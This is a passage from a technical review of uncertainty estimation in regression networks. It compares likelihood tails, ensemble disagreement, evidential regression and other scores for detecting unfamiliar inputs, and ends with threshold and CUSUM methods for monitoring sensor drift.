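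*Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression* (2023) compared several noise distributions and also chose the Laplace, to make the estimate of outcome noise more robust. It used a separate output to detect unfamiliar inputs.

There seems to be no independent replication of the Gaussian–Laplace comparison. A replication would not take many resources. The Ecosyste.ms index page for the public code, *uncertainty-robustness-deep-regression-benchmark*, lists pretrained models and download scripts for both image datasets. However, the retraining command in its instructions offers only evidential, dropout and ensemble models, so a replicator might have to add the Gaussian and Laplace models. The most useful design would train a Gaussian and a Laplace network on both clean and faulty labels, with more than three runs each, and report the AUROC. If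 the Laplace network does better only with faulty labels, removing the faults would be an alternative to switching from Gaussian to Laplace.

### Noisy outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

A more basic objection applies whatever likelihood the model uses. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's uncertainty about an outcome is not evidence that its input is unfamiliar. Their experiments mostly use image classifiers. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and one that learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other.

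They measured both failures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the familiar images had several valid labels, uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores were no better than chance at detecting images of striped textures, which the classifiers had not trained on. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

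The objection also applies to regression. Suppose a network correctly predicts the noise level of every photograph, familiar or unfamiliar. Half the photographs from the flats have depth noise of 1 centimetre and half have 3 centimetres. If the warehouse photographs all have noise of 2 centimetres, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If they all have noise of 0.5 centimetres, the AUROC is zero, because every unfamiliar photograph scores below every familiar one.

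Real networks also predict high noise on familiar inputs. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) found that the predicted noise in depth images is highest at object edges and sharp changes in lighting, which are common in familiar rooms. Baumann and colleagues trained networks to estimate vegetation from satellite radar. The predicted noise variance was 0.103 over water, which the training data included, and 0.036 elsewhere, so a threshold on it would mostly flag rivers and lakes. They also compared a network trained on all types of land with one trained only on water, wetland and ice. On the types excluded from the second network's training, the two networks differed less in their predicted noise than in how much their subnetworks disagreed.

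#### Possible replies

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Li and colleagues, but other work suggests several. One is that such scores often separate datasets in practice, as on ApolloScape. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes do well on benchmarks, but argue that success depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs happen to produce uncertain predictions, which a user cannot assume for the next dataset. *probly* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods on ImageNet classifiers, still treats out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a standard test. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat a single model's uncertainty on that test, but not when the task was to abstain on likely mistakes. This suggests that a single model's uncertainty is a better guide to errors than to unfamiliarity.

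A robot's operator may care only about whether the predicted depth is wrong, not whether the photograph is unfamiliar. Predicted spread is at least the right kind of quantity for this purpose, because training fits it to the size of the errors, but it does so only on familiar inputs. A test of error detection should therefore measure how well predicted spread ranks errors on shifted data. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is at best a proxy for this.

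Another approach is to train the model to be uncertain on unusual inputs. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their benchmarks but reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects photographed or drawn in new ways. They also added a class for unfamiliar objects, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice. Bramlage and Curio's method avoids the loss of accuracy because it keeps the depth-prediction network frozen. It is unclear whether mirrored rooms prepare it for shifts other than the one to street scenes.

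Finally, one could ignore the outcome, estimate the density of the inputs, and flag those with low density. This tests for unfamiliar inputs more directly, but the best score also depends on the density of the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging inputs with low density under the exact familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it also flags large negative values, which almost never come from the unfamiliar distribution. A deliberately wrong model centred far below zero gives 0.92, the best possible value here, but choosing that model requires knowing which direction the unfamiliar inputs lie in.

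### Detection and error in materials data

*MOOD*, the materials benchmark, measures how closely error is related to unfamiliarity when networks predict five properties of crystals, such as stiffness and refractive index. The unfamiliar materials are a group missing from the training data, for example all nitrides or all cubic crystals. The benchmark scores the networks' internal features rather than a predicted spread, so it does not directly test this section's method. It is still relevant because a scale output depends only on the information those features retain.

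The best of the 15 detectors measured how closely a material's features matched those of its nearest training example. Its average AUROC was 0.531, close to the chance level of 0.5, and it exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. Classifiers trained on labelled examples found usable signal in the features only for refractive index and shear stiffness, where they averaged about 0.60, and stayed at chance for the other three properties.

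*MOOD*'s explanation is that a network keeps the information it needs to make its prediction. Refractive index depends strongly on chemical composition, so a network that predicts it should preserve information about composition. A material's resistance to compression depends on coarser quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without encoding whether the material is a nitride. If this is right, adding a scale output to such a network would not help much under any likelihood, unless training with that output changed the features.

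The detectors were better at flagging unfamiliar materials when the model's predictions for those materials were less accurate. In the 153 settings where the error was higher on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones, the best detector's AUROC rose by about 0.18 each time the ratio of the two errors doubled, and this ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC. The detector failed most often where the shift did little to increase the error.

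*MOOD* also checked whether abstaining on the materials with the highest detector scores removes the largest errors. On a scale where random abstention gets 0 and abstaining in exact order of error gets 1, the detectors' results ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. Detector scores therefore contain some information about error even where they cannot identify unfamiliar materials, but using them to abstain would still leave in most bad predictions.

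### Thresholds and base rates

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar and that the detector catches 95% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar photographs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the detector catches a share $t$ of them and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of correct flags is

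$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

A detector this good is unusual. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both bell-shaped with equal spread, catching 95% of unfamiliar inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUROC of 0.99. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80, about what Bramlage and Curio got without augmentation, would catch only 32% at the same false-alarm rate. The table gives the share of flags that are correct for both detectors.

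| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC 0.99 | AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 6% |
| 10% | 68% | 42% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |

The AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so it does not show this problem. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. Random scores give an area equal to the share of unfamiliar inputs, which is 0.01 in the example. Because the area depends on this share, the test set needs a realistic mix. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images gives a much larger area than the same scores would give in use.

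Raising the threshold improves precision, but the detector misses more unfamiliar photographs. If the better detector uses the 99.5th percentile of held-out scores instead of the 95th, it catches 76% of unfamiliar photographs, and about 61% of the photographs it flags are unfamiliar. But with 1,000 held-out photographs, only the top five scores determine that threshold, so the actual false-alarm rate could easily be half or twice the intended 0.5%.

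The best threshold also depends on how disruptive a flag is. If a flag makes the robot slow down for a few seconds, five false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable. If every flag sends an engineer to the site, the same detector is probably useless. In the original example, flagging is worthwhile overall if missing an unfamiliar photograph is more than about 5.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

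Counting flags over many photographs is more informative than checking a single photograph. Among 1,000 independent familiar photographs, the 5% threshold produces about 50 flags, give or take 7. If 1% of the photographs are unfamiliar, the better detector flags about 59, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the robot has moved to a warehouse where half the photographs are unfamiliar, the detector flags about 500. Consecutive photographs from a moving robot look alike, so the variation will be larger than 7, and the operator should measure it on complete held-out runs.

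## Adding disagreement between models to the score

A single network's predicted spread mostly measures noise in the outcome, which can be low even for an unfamiliar photograph. Training several networks on the same data provides another signal, because networks that agree about bedrooms may disagree about streets. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the most common version in 2017, deep ensembles, which contain several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. A Bayesian network provides the same signal through repeated draws of its weights. Many detectors add this disagreement to the predicted noise. The tail assumption can then change which inputs look unfamiliar, even if the predicted scales stay the same.

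### Splitting the predicted variance

Suppose $M$ networks predict means $\mu_m(x)$ and noise variances $v_m(x)$ for one input, and the combined prediction gives each network's distribution equal weight. Its variance is

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m v_m(x)}_{\text{average noise variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the predicted means. The noise variance is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a Bayesian network, the sums run over draws of the weights.

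For example, if two networks predict depths of 2.9 and 3.1 metres for a pixel, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the noise variance and the disagreement are both 100 square centimetres. The combined standard deviation is about 14 centimetres. If the networks predict 2.5 and 3.5 metres for a pixel in a street, again each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the disagreement rises to 2,500 square centimetres and the combined standard deviation to about 51 centimetres.

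This measure of disagreement compares only the means. Two networks that both predict 3.0 metres have a disagreement of zero, even if one has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and the other 50. Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues therefore use broader measures in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021). One averages the variances of all the distribution parameters that the networks output, including the scale. Another averages the Wasserstein distance between each network's predicted distribution and the combined one. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

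Estimates of disagreement from a few networks are also imprecise. If the predictions of five networks scatter around a common value like draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of the estimated disagreement is about 70% of the true disagreement. With 50 draws from a Bayesian network, it falls to about 20%. Averaging over the pixels of a photograph helps less than it would if errors at different pixels were independent, because a network that overestimates one pixel's depth usually overestimates its neighbours' too.

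### When networks disagree

Training makes the networks' predictions similar where there are data, but lets them differ elsewhere. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates this with an input feature that hardly varies during training. Suppose the height of the robot's camera is one of the networks' inputs, and the camera was always 40 centimetres above the floor during training. The data cannot separate the effect of height from a constant, so each network may give height a different weight and offset this with its other parameters. The predictions stay similar while the camera is at 40 centimetres, but move apart if someone raises it.

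Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks become almost linear outside the training range. If the networks' slopes differ, their disagreement grows with the square of the distance from the data. But the slopes may not differ, and networks with the same design and data may all continue the same wrong trend. This may partly explain the ensemble's low coverage under hard shift in the engineering benchmark. In an ensemble of trees, disagreement stops growing beyond the last thresholds.

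A Bayesian model's behaviour away from its training data depends on the prior. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and noise variance, the variance of the function at a new input depends on the training inputs but not on the outcomes. Cervera and colleagues point out that with an RBF kernel, this variance can reflect how common an input was in training even if the likelihood is wrong. They know of no similar guarantee for Bayesian neural networks in general, where the prior, the likelihood and the training outcomes may all affect uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

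Disagreement has still worked well in some of the depth experiments. Bramlage and Curio's ensemble detected mirrored rooms much better than their single predicted variance did.

### How the tail can reverse the ranking

The noise variance is $\sigma^2$ for a Gaussian, $2b^2$ for a Laplace and $\tau^2\nu/(\nu-2)$ for a Student-t. The constant that multiplies the squared scale doesn't affect a ranking by noise variance alone, but when the score also includes disagreement, it determines how much weight the noise gets relative to the disagreement.

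Suppose a familiar but noisy input has a squared scale of 2 and a disagreement of 0.1, while an unfamiliar input has a squared scale of 1 and a disagreement of 1.5. The table gives each input's total variance under each family if the squared scales stay the same.

| Family | Factor | Familiar, noisy | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Student-t, $\nu=10$ | 1.25 | 2.6 | 2.75 |
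| Student-t, $\nu=5$ | 1.67 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Laplace | 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Student-t, $\nu=3$ | 3 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The unfamiliar input scores higher than the familiar one under the Gaussian, but lower under the Laplace and under any Student-t with $\nu$ below 7. If all familiar inputs were like the first one and all unfamiliar inputs like the second, switching from the Gaussian to the Student-t with $\nu=3$ would reduce the AUROC from 1 to 0.

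However, well-fitted families would not all have the same scale. If the true noise variance at the familiar input is 2, a correct fit has $\sigma^2=2$ for the Gaussian, $b^2=1$ for the Laplace and $\tau^2=2/3$ for the Student-t with $\nu=3$. The total is 2.1 in every case. Two models with the same disagreement can rank the inputs differently only if at least one of them has the wrong noise variance. A reversal therefore indicates misfit and does not show that heavy tails are bad for detection in general.

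Maximum likelihood training does not always prevent this misfit. Cervera and colleagues show that the best-fitting Gaussian with a free mean and variance matches the true mean and variance, whatever the shape of the noise. The other families lack this property. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the best-fitting Student-t with $\nu=3$ has a squared scale of about 0.63, which implies a variance of 1.89. Multiplying both noise variances in the example by 1.89 gives totals of 3.9 for the familiar input and 3.4 for the unfamiliar one, so the ranking is still reversed after training. The overestimate is only 22% for $\nu=5$ and 27% for the Laplace, too small to reverse the ranking here.

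The simplest solution is to use the disagreement alone as the score. The disagreement is 0.1 for the familiar input and 1.5 for the unfamiliar one under every family, and it stays finite when $\nu\le2$ makes the total variance infinite. The likelihood can then affect detection only by changing the means the networks learn. A prediction interval still has to include the noise.

Some effects of noise remain even when the score uses only disagreement between models. In linear regression, for example, the uncertainty about the mean is proportional to the noise variance, because noisier outcomes make the line harder to estimate. A familiar type of photograph can therefore have a high score if its labels are noisy and it has few training examples.

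### When all the networks share a wrong assumption

A prediction can be unsafe even when the models disagree little. Cervera and colleagues show this with a problem where the outcome is close to either $x^3-50$ or $x^3+50$, with equal probability, and the noise around each has a standard deviation of 3. They compare it to a car approaching a fork, where steering left or right is fine but steering between them is not.

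The three models compared were a Gaussian with a fixed variance, a Gaussian with a predicted variance, and a normalising flow, which transforms a simple distribution into one of almost any shape. The Gaussian with fixed variance learned the mean, $x^3$, which is almost never close to the outcome. In its Bayesian version, different draws of the weights gave nearly the same mean inside the training range, so the disagreement there almost vanished. That is the right result for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a user who acted on the mean because disagreement was low would steer the car between the lanes. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model in the chosen family fits best, and does not test whether the family is suitable.

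With 50 training points, the test NLL was 144.5 for the fixed-variance Gaussian, 5.4 for the Gaussian with predicted variance and 3.8 for the flow. Bayesian versions had almost the same values. The reported squared error implies that the fixed variance was 9, the noise variance around a single branch. The variance across both branches is 2,509, and with that value the fixed-variance Gaussian would have had an NLL of about 5.3. Nearly all of its gap to the flow therefore came from the wrong variance, and only about 1.5 came from the shape of the distribution.

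The more flexible likelihood, a flow, did not help with detection. Cervera and colleagues trained models on inputs between −4 and 4 and examined their predictions out to ±6. The flow fitted the data best within the training range, but its entropy was lowest outside it. The fixed-variance Gaussian had the same entropy everywhere, so only its Bayesian version could detect unfamiliar inputs.

Disagreement between draws of the weights did better, and was lowest inside the training range for all three likelihoods. Cervera and colleagues warn that such one-dimensional examples can make Bayesian networks look like better detectors than they are. They did not test a Laplace or Student-t likelihood or report an AUROC, so their results are only indirect evidence about tail assumptions. The results do show that a better fit to familiar outcomes doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

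A flexible likelihood also does worse when the simple one is right. On a version of the problem with one branch, Gaussian noise and 20 training points, the fixed-variance Gaussian had the best NLL (2.70), compared with 3.36 for the predicted-variance Gaussian and 3.43 for the flow.

### Evidential regression

Training and running several networks is expensive. *Deep Evidential Regression* replaces them with one network that predicts a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian:

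$$\mu\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega}\right),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha,\beta)$$

For each input, the network outputs a predicted value $\gamma$ and three other parameters, $\omega>0$, $\alpha>1$ and $\beta>0$. Larger values of $\omega$ and $\alpha$ mean more evidence about the mean and the variance, respectively, as if the network had been trained on that many observations of this input.

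Each draw from this distribution is like one member of an ensemble. The noise variance and the disagreement have simple formulas:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{\omega(\alpha-1)}$$

Averaging over all the draws gives a Student-t for the outcome, with location $\gamma$ and

$$\nu=2\alpha,\qquad \tau^2=\frac{\beta(1+\omega)}{\omega\alpha}$$

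The variance of this Student-t, $\tau^2\nu/(\nu-2)$, equals the noise variance plus the disagreement, just as in an ensemble.

Unlike an ordinary Student-t model, evidential regression assumes that the noise is Gaussian, and the tail is heavy only because the variance is uncertain. More evidence should therefore make the tail lighter. At $\alpha=2.5$ the prediction has $\nu=5$, while at $\alpha=50$ it has $\nu=100$ and is almost Gaussian. But the errors of a depth camera that occasionally fails stay heavy-tailed no matter how many readings there are. The likelihood of a single outcome is the same under both explanations, so we cannot tell from a small fitted $\nu$ which one is right.

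Training minimises the NLL of the Student-t plus a penalty proportional to

$$|y-\gamma|\,(2\omega+\alpha)$$

The penalty is meant to reduce the evidence where predictions are wrong. On nine standard regression datasets, the method's NLL was the best or statistically tied for the best, compared with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of five networks. It took about a quarter of the ensembles' computing time per prediction.

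#### Parameters that the likelihood cannot identify

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) objects that the likelihood cannot determine how much of the variance is noise and how much is disagreement. A Student-t has three parameters, but the network predicts four. The predicted distribution stays the same when $\omega$ and $\beta$ change together so that $\beta(1+\omega)/\omega$ is constant. The table gives three examples with $\alpha=3$ and $\tau^2=2$.

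| $\omega$ | $\beta$ | Noise variance | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.45 | 2.73 | 0.27 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 3 |

All three rows have the same likelihood for any outcome, so more data would not help to choose between them. The penalty differs between them, but it is lower for a smaller $\omega$ whenever the prediction is not exact. Reducing the penalty as far as possible would send $\omega$ to zero and attribute all the variance to disagreement, whatever the data. This objection applies to the split, not to the total variance or the prediction intervals, which depend only on the Student-t.

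In practice, training stops long before $\omega$ reaches zero. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a cubic curve with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. Large errors early in training reduced $\omega$ fastest, so its final value depended mostly on how quickly the network had learned each part of the curve. The predicted disagreement was large outside the training range, as a user would want. But the predicted standard deviation of the noise reached only about 0.7, while the Student-t's scale was close to the correct value of 3.

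Within the training range, $\alpha$ settled near 2, which means $\nu\approx4$. The training procedure produced this heavy tail. The noise was Gaussian and there was plenty of data, so neither heavy-tailed noise nor a lack of data explains it.

#### Repairs and replies

Meinert and colleagues propose using the Student-t's scale to measure noise and $1/\sqrt\omega$ to measure unfamiliarity. They also divide the residual in the penalty by the scale, so that noisy regions do not automatically lose evidence. In a simulation with different noise levels on the two sides of a narrow peak, a loss modified along these lines separated noise from poor fit better than the original loss did.

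The proposed $1/\sqrt\omega$ worked less well on depth prediction, where it was less useful than the original disagreement. That disagreement was almost the same as the Student-t's scale, so the evidential score for detecting street scenes was close to an ordinary predicted spread from one network.

They then trained a plain Gaussian network on the same indoor images. Its predicted standard deviation separated these images from ApolloScape street scenes better after 45,000 training steps than after 26,000, although its calibration got worse. Training time can therefore affect detection performance even when the likelihood stays the same, so comparisons between likelihood families, such as the one by Nair and colleagues, should check several stopping points.

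Meinert and colleagues accept the main defence of evidential regression, which is practical. If people use the score only to choose which predictions to check, it has to rank inputs well, but its numerical value matters little. The method also needs no unfamiliar examples for training. Meinert and colleagues recommend treating it as a heuristic and validating it for each application.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, make a broader objection, mainly about classifiers. They prove that many evidential training objectives fit the predicted distribution to a fixed target whose spread depends on a setting the user chooses. The measured epistemic uncertainty therefore does not vanish even with unlimited data. Their proof covers two regression methods but not the loss of *Deep Evidential Regression*, for which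 they refer to the analysis by Meinert and colleagues.

Their remedy uses an ensemble again, but only during training. They train several models on random subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the spread of the models' predictions. The spread now reflects how much the predictions depend on the particular training data, and prediction still needs only one network. On image classification, this approach was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. Its main drawback is the computation needed to train all the models first.

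### Making the spread grow away from the data

Other methods directly make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. Segonne and colleagues do this with pseudo-inputs, and Detlefsen and colleagues blend the predicted variance with a preset one. Another approach places a Gaussian process on a network's internal features and trains the features to preserve distances between inputs. All of these methods require choosing a measure of distance or density, and a large distance does not always mean a large error.

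Slavutsky and Blei use a classifier with one input to illustrate the problem. If the training data lie close to the boundary between two classes, the classifier can still be accurate far from the data, because it has learned where the boundary is. If the training data lie only at the two extremes, the classifier may put the boundary in the wrong place and make errors in the middle. A distance-based score would raise the uncertainty in both cases.

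#### A posterior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei let the distribution over the weights depend on the input being predicted. An ordinary Bayesian network uses the same posterior for every input. In their method, the prior includes the new input $x^*$ as well as the training inputs:

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:n},x^*)\propto\exp\left(\int\Bigl[\sum_i\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Bigr]dy\right)$$

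A second network takes the features of the new input and the average features of the training data, and outputs a Gaussian posterior for the weights of the final layer. Training this network requires examples of shifts, which Slavutsky and Blei create by drawing small random samples from the training data. The mix of inputs differs by chance from sample to sample. They report that their method is more accurate and better calibrated than existing methods on simulated and real data with covariate shift.

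The reason for expecting more uncertainty is clearer for classification than for regression. With two classes, the term for $x^*$ favours weights that give each class a probability near one half, so the prediction becomes less certain. For continuous outcomes, the method averages over values from a fixed range and uses a Gaussian with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the new term is then proportional to

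$$-\bigl(f_\theta(x^*)-c\bigr)^2$$

where $f_\theta(x^*)$ is the predicted mean and $c$ is the middle of the range. This favours weights that predict a value near $c$. If the final layer is linear, the exact posterior then has *less* disagreement at $x^*$ than it would without the term. The approximations in the full method may change this, so anyone using it for regression should check that disagreement does increase on a shifted test set.

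#### Hyperspherical confidence mapping

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, use neither a likelihood nor several networks, so there is no tail to choose. Their network splits a vector of outcomes $y$ into a magnitude $R$ and a direction $d$ of length one. It predicts both, without a strict requirement that the predicted direction have length one, and uses the violation as the score:

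$$u(x)=\hat R(x)\,\Bigl|\,\lVert\hat d(x)\rVert-1\,\Bigr|$$

Noise affects this score because unit vectors that point in different directions have an average shorter than one. For example, two unit vectors 60 degrees apart have an average of length 0.87. The score is also related geometrically to the error. If the predicted magnitude is correct, the true outcome lies on a sphere of radius $\hat R$ and the prediction $\hat R\hat d$ lies a distance $u$ from that sphere, so the error is at least $u$. This bound can fail if the magnitude is wrong.

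A single outcome has no direction beyond its sign, so Choi and colleagues duplicate it to form the vector $(y,y)$. If the outcome is always positive, as an untransformed depth is, this vector always points the same way. Noise then does not shorten the average direction vector, so a perfectly fitted network would score zero however noisy the outcome is. The method therefore seems better suited to outcomes with several components.

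They tested it on indoor depth images with random noise added to the photographs, and on semiconductor wafers, where the task is to predict 25 measurements of etched holes from a light spectrum. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and error, and the root mean square error (RMSE) of the predictions.

| Method | Depth: correlation | Depth: RMSE | Wafers: correlation | Wafers: RMSE |
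|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 0.14 | 0.124 | −0.18 | 4.79 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.26 | 0.119 | −0.06 | 6.56 |
| Ensemble | 0.47 | 0.123 | 0.12 | 4.68 |
| Hyperspherical mapping | 0.54 | 0.149 | 0.76 | 5.40 |

The hyperspherical score ranked errors best on both tasks, by a wide margin on the wafers. However, the hyperspherical model's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's. After rescaling on held-out data, three of its predicted standard deviations covered about 92% of errors on each task, compared with 98% and 94% for the ensemble and a target of 99.7%.

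Choi and colleagues also added strong noise to the inputs of six standard regression datasets. Their method's confidence fell clearly on all six and the ensemble's on only three, while the other two methods' confidence hardly changed. The hyperspherical score had the highest rank correlation with error on four datasets, but its network also had the largest RMSE on four. On the power plant data its RMSE was 387, against 49 for evidential regression. Each score was used to rank its own model's errors, and errors that grow enormously with the added noise may be easier to rank. It would be fairer to test all the scores on the errors of one fixed predictor.

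These regression results do not include an AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. On image classification, Choi and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.85 for the basic method and about 0.90 for an ensemble. Training on blends of images from different classes raised the hyperspherical method's AUROC to 0.89, close to the ensemble's but with a single network.

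## Detecting a shift once outcomes arrive

Once the depth readings arrive, the operator can compare each one with its predicted distribution. Unlike the scores in the last two sections, this comparison can reveal a drifting depth sensor, and it depends directly on the assumed tail.

### How surprising one outcome is

Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, call the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an observed outcome its surprisal. They convert it to a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at least as surprising. For the Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t, this is the chance of an error at least as large in either direction. An error of six standard deviations has a tail probability of about 2 in a billion under the Gaussian, 2 in 10,000 under the Laplace and 6 in 10,000 under the Student-t with $\nu=5$.

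Suppose the robot makes 10,000 predictions a day and raises an alarm whenever an error exceeds four standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian, as the model assumes, it will raise about 0.6 false alarms a day. If the noise is Student-t with $\nu=5$ and the same variance, it will raise about 36 a day even when there is no shift. An operator who gets that many will probably start to ignore them.

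A heavy-tailed model can cause the opposite error, a missed shift. Under the Student-t, the threshold that gives 0.6 alarms a day is about 9.5 standard deviations, or 95 centimetres for a pixel with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Suppose the noise is Gaussian both before and after a shift that moves the average reading 30 centimetres away from the prediction. The Gaussian threshold of 40 centimetres then flags 16% of readings, about 1,600 a day. The Student-t threshold flags fewer than one in ten billion, because errors of 30 or 50 centimetres are well below it.

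### Setting the threshold from past outcomes

Both mistakes come from computing the threshold with the model's own formula. If the threshold is instead taken from held-out errors, a Gaussian model and a Student-t model with fixed $\nu$ flag the same readings when they have the same locations and proportional scales, as with conformal intervals.

Hyndman and Frazier tested this on 1,000 simulated outcomes from a Gaussian and from Student-t distributions with $\nu=4$ and $\nu=1$. They computed surprisals under a Gaussian model and a Student-t model with $\nu=4$. When the model was wrong, tail probabilities from its formula were far too large if its tail was too heavy and far too small if its tail was too light. Under both models, the share of observed surprisals at least as large as a given surprisal was a good estimate of its tail probability.

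Setting a threshold that raises alarms only rarely requires a lot of past data, however. Hyndman and Frazier suggest at least ten past outcomes beyond the threshold. For 0.6 alarms a day, that means about 160,000 readings, or 16 days of predictions. When there are fewer readings, they fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to the largest 10% of surprisals and extrapolate from it.

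This extrapolation also depends on the assumed tail. If the outcomes follow a Student-t distribution, their surprisals have a power-law tail under a Gaussian model but an exponential tail, which is easier to extrapolate, under a Student-t model. In a simulation with skewed outcomes, a Student-t reference model did nearly as well as the true distribution, while a Gaussian one did noticeably worse even in large samples. Hyndman and Frazier conclude that it is safer to assume a tail that is too heavy than one that is too light.

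Raw NLL values are also hard to compare when the predicted scale varies. A perfect prediction with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres has the same Gaussian NLL as a prediction with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre that misses by 2.4 centimetres. For single outcomes, a threshold on the tail probability or the standardised error works better. The reference data must also come from before the period being monitored, because a rule that flags the most surprising 1% of each day's readings will still flag only 1% of them if the sensor breaks.

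### Adding up errors over a window

A small drift rarely produces a single extreme error, so a monitor has to combine many outcomes to detect it. The simplest way is to sum a score over a window of outcomes and compare the total with its usual range. The choice of score matters much more for a sum than for a single outcome.

The table gives an example with 100 readings and Gaussian noise of 10 centimetres. It shows how far each sum moves, in units of its ordinary standard deviation, if one reading is wrong by a metre or if every reading is 5 centimetres too long.

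| Score summed over 100 readings | One 1 m fault | 5 cm drift in every reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Laplace NLL | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Student-t NLL, $\nu=5$ | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Gaussian NLL, capped at an error of 30 cm | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Signed error | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With the alarm threshold set at three standard deviations, the Gaussian NLL raises an alarm for one Kinect fault but misses a drift that affects every reading. The other three NLL scores correctly raise no alarm for the fault, but they also miss the drift because they discard the sign of the error. The sum of signed errors detects the drift easily.

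The scores still differ in how strongly they respond to drift when their thresholds are taken from past windows. If the ordinary noise is Student-t with $\nu=5$, the sum of squared errors varies twice as much from window to window as it would with Gaussian noise, so its threshold must be higher. The 5-centimetre drift then moves the sum of squared errors by only 0.9 of its standard deviations, and the sum of absolute errors by 1.7.

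A sum of signed errors will mostly miss a shift that only adds noise. Wood and colleagues point out that shifts in time series often appear in the spread of the residuals rather than the mean. The NLL is better for detecting these shifts. If the noise doubles in the example, the Gaussian NLL sum rises by 21 standard deviations and the Laplace sum by 13. It makes sense to monitor both a signed and an unsigned score.

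### A cumulative-sum monitor

A fixed window works best for drifts of a particular size, since a short window misses small drifts and a long one is slow to show large ones. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, effectively chooses the start of the window from the data. It works as follows:

1. Divide each error by its predicted standard deviation to get $z_t$.
2. Choose the smallest drift worth detecting, $\delta$ standard deviations.
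3. For each reading, compute the log-likelihood ratio $\ell_t=\log p(z_t-\delta)-\log p(z_t)$, where $p$ is the assumed noise density. It is positive if the drift explains the reading better than no drift does.
4. Update the sum with $S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell_t)$, starting from zero.
5. Raise an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

A second sum with $-\delta$ covers drift in the other direction. For Gaussian noise, $\ell_t=\delta z_t-\delta^2/2$.

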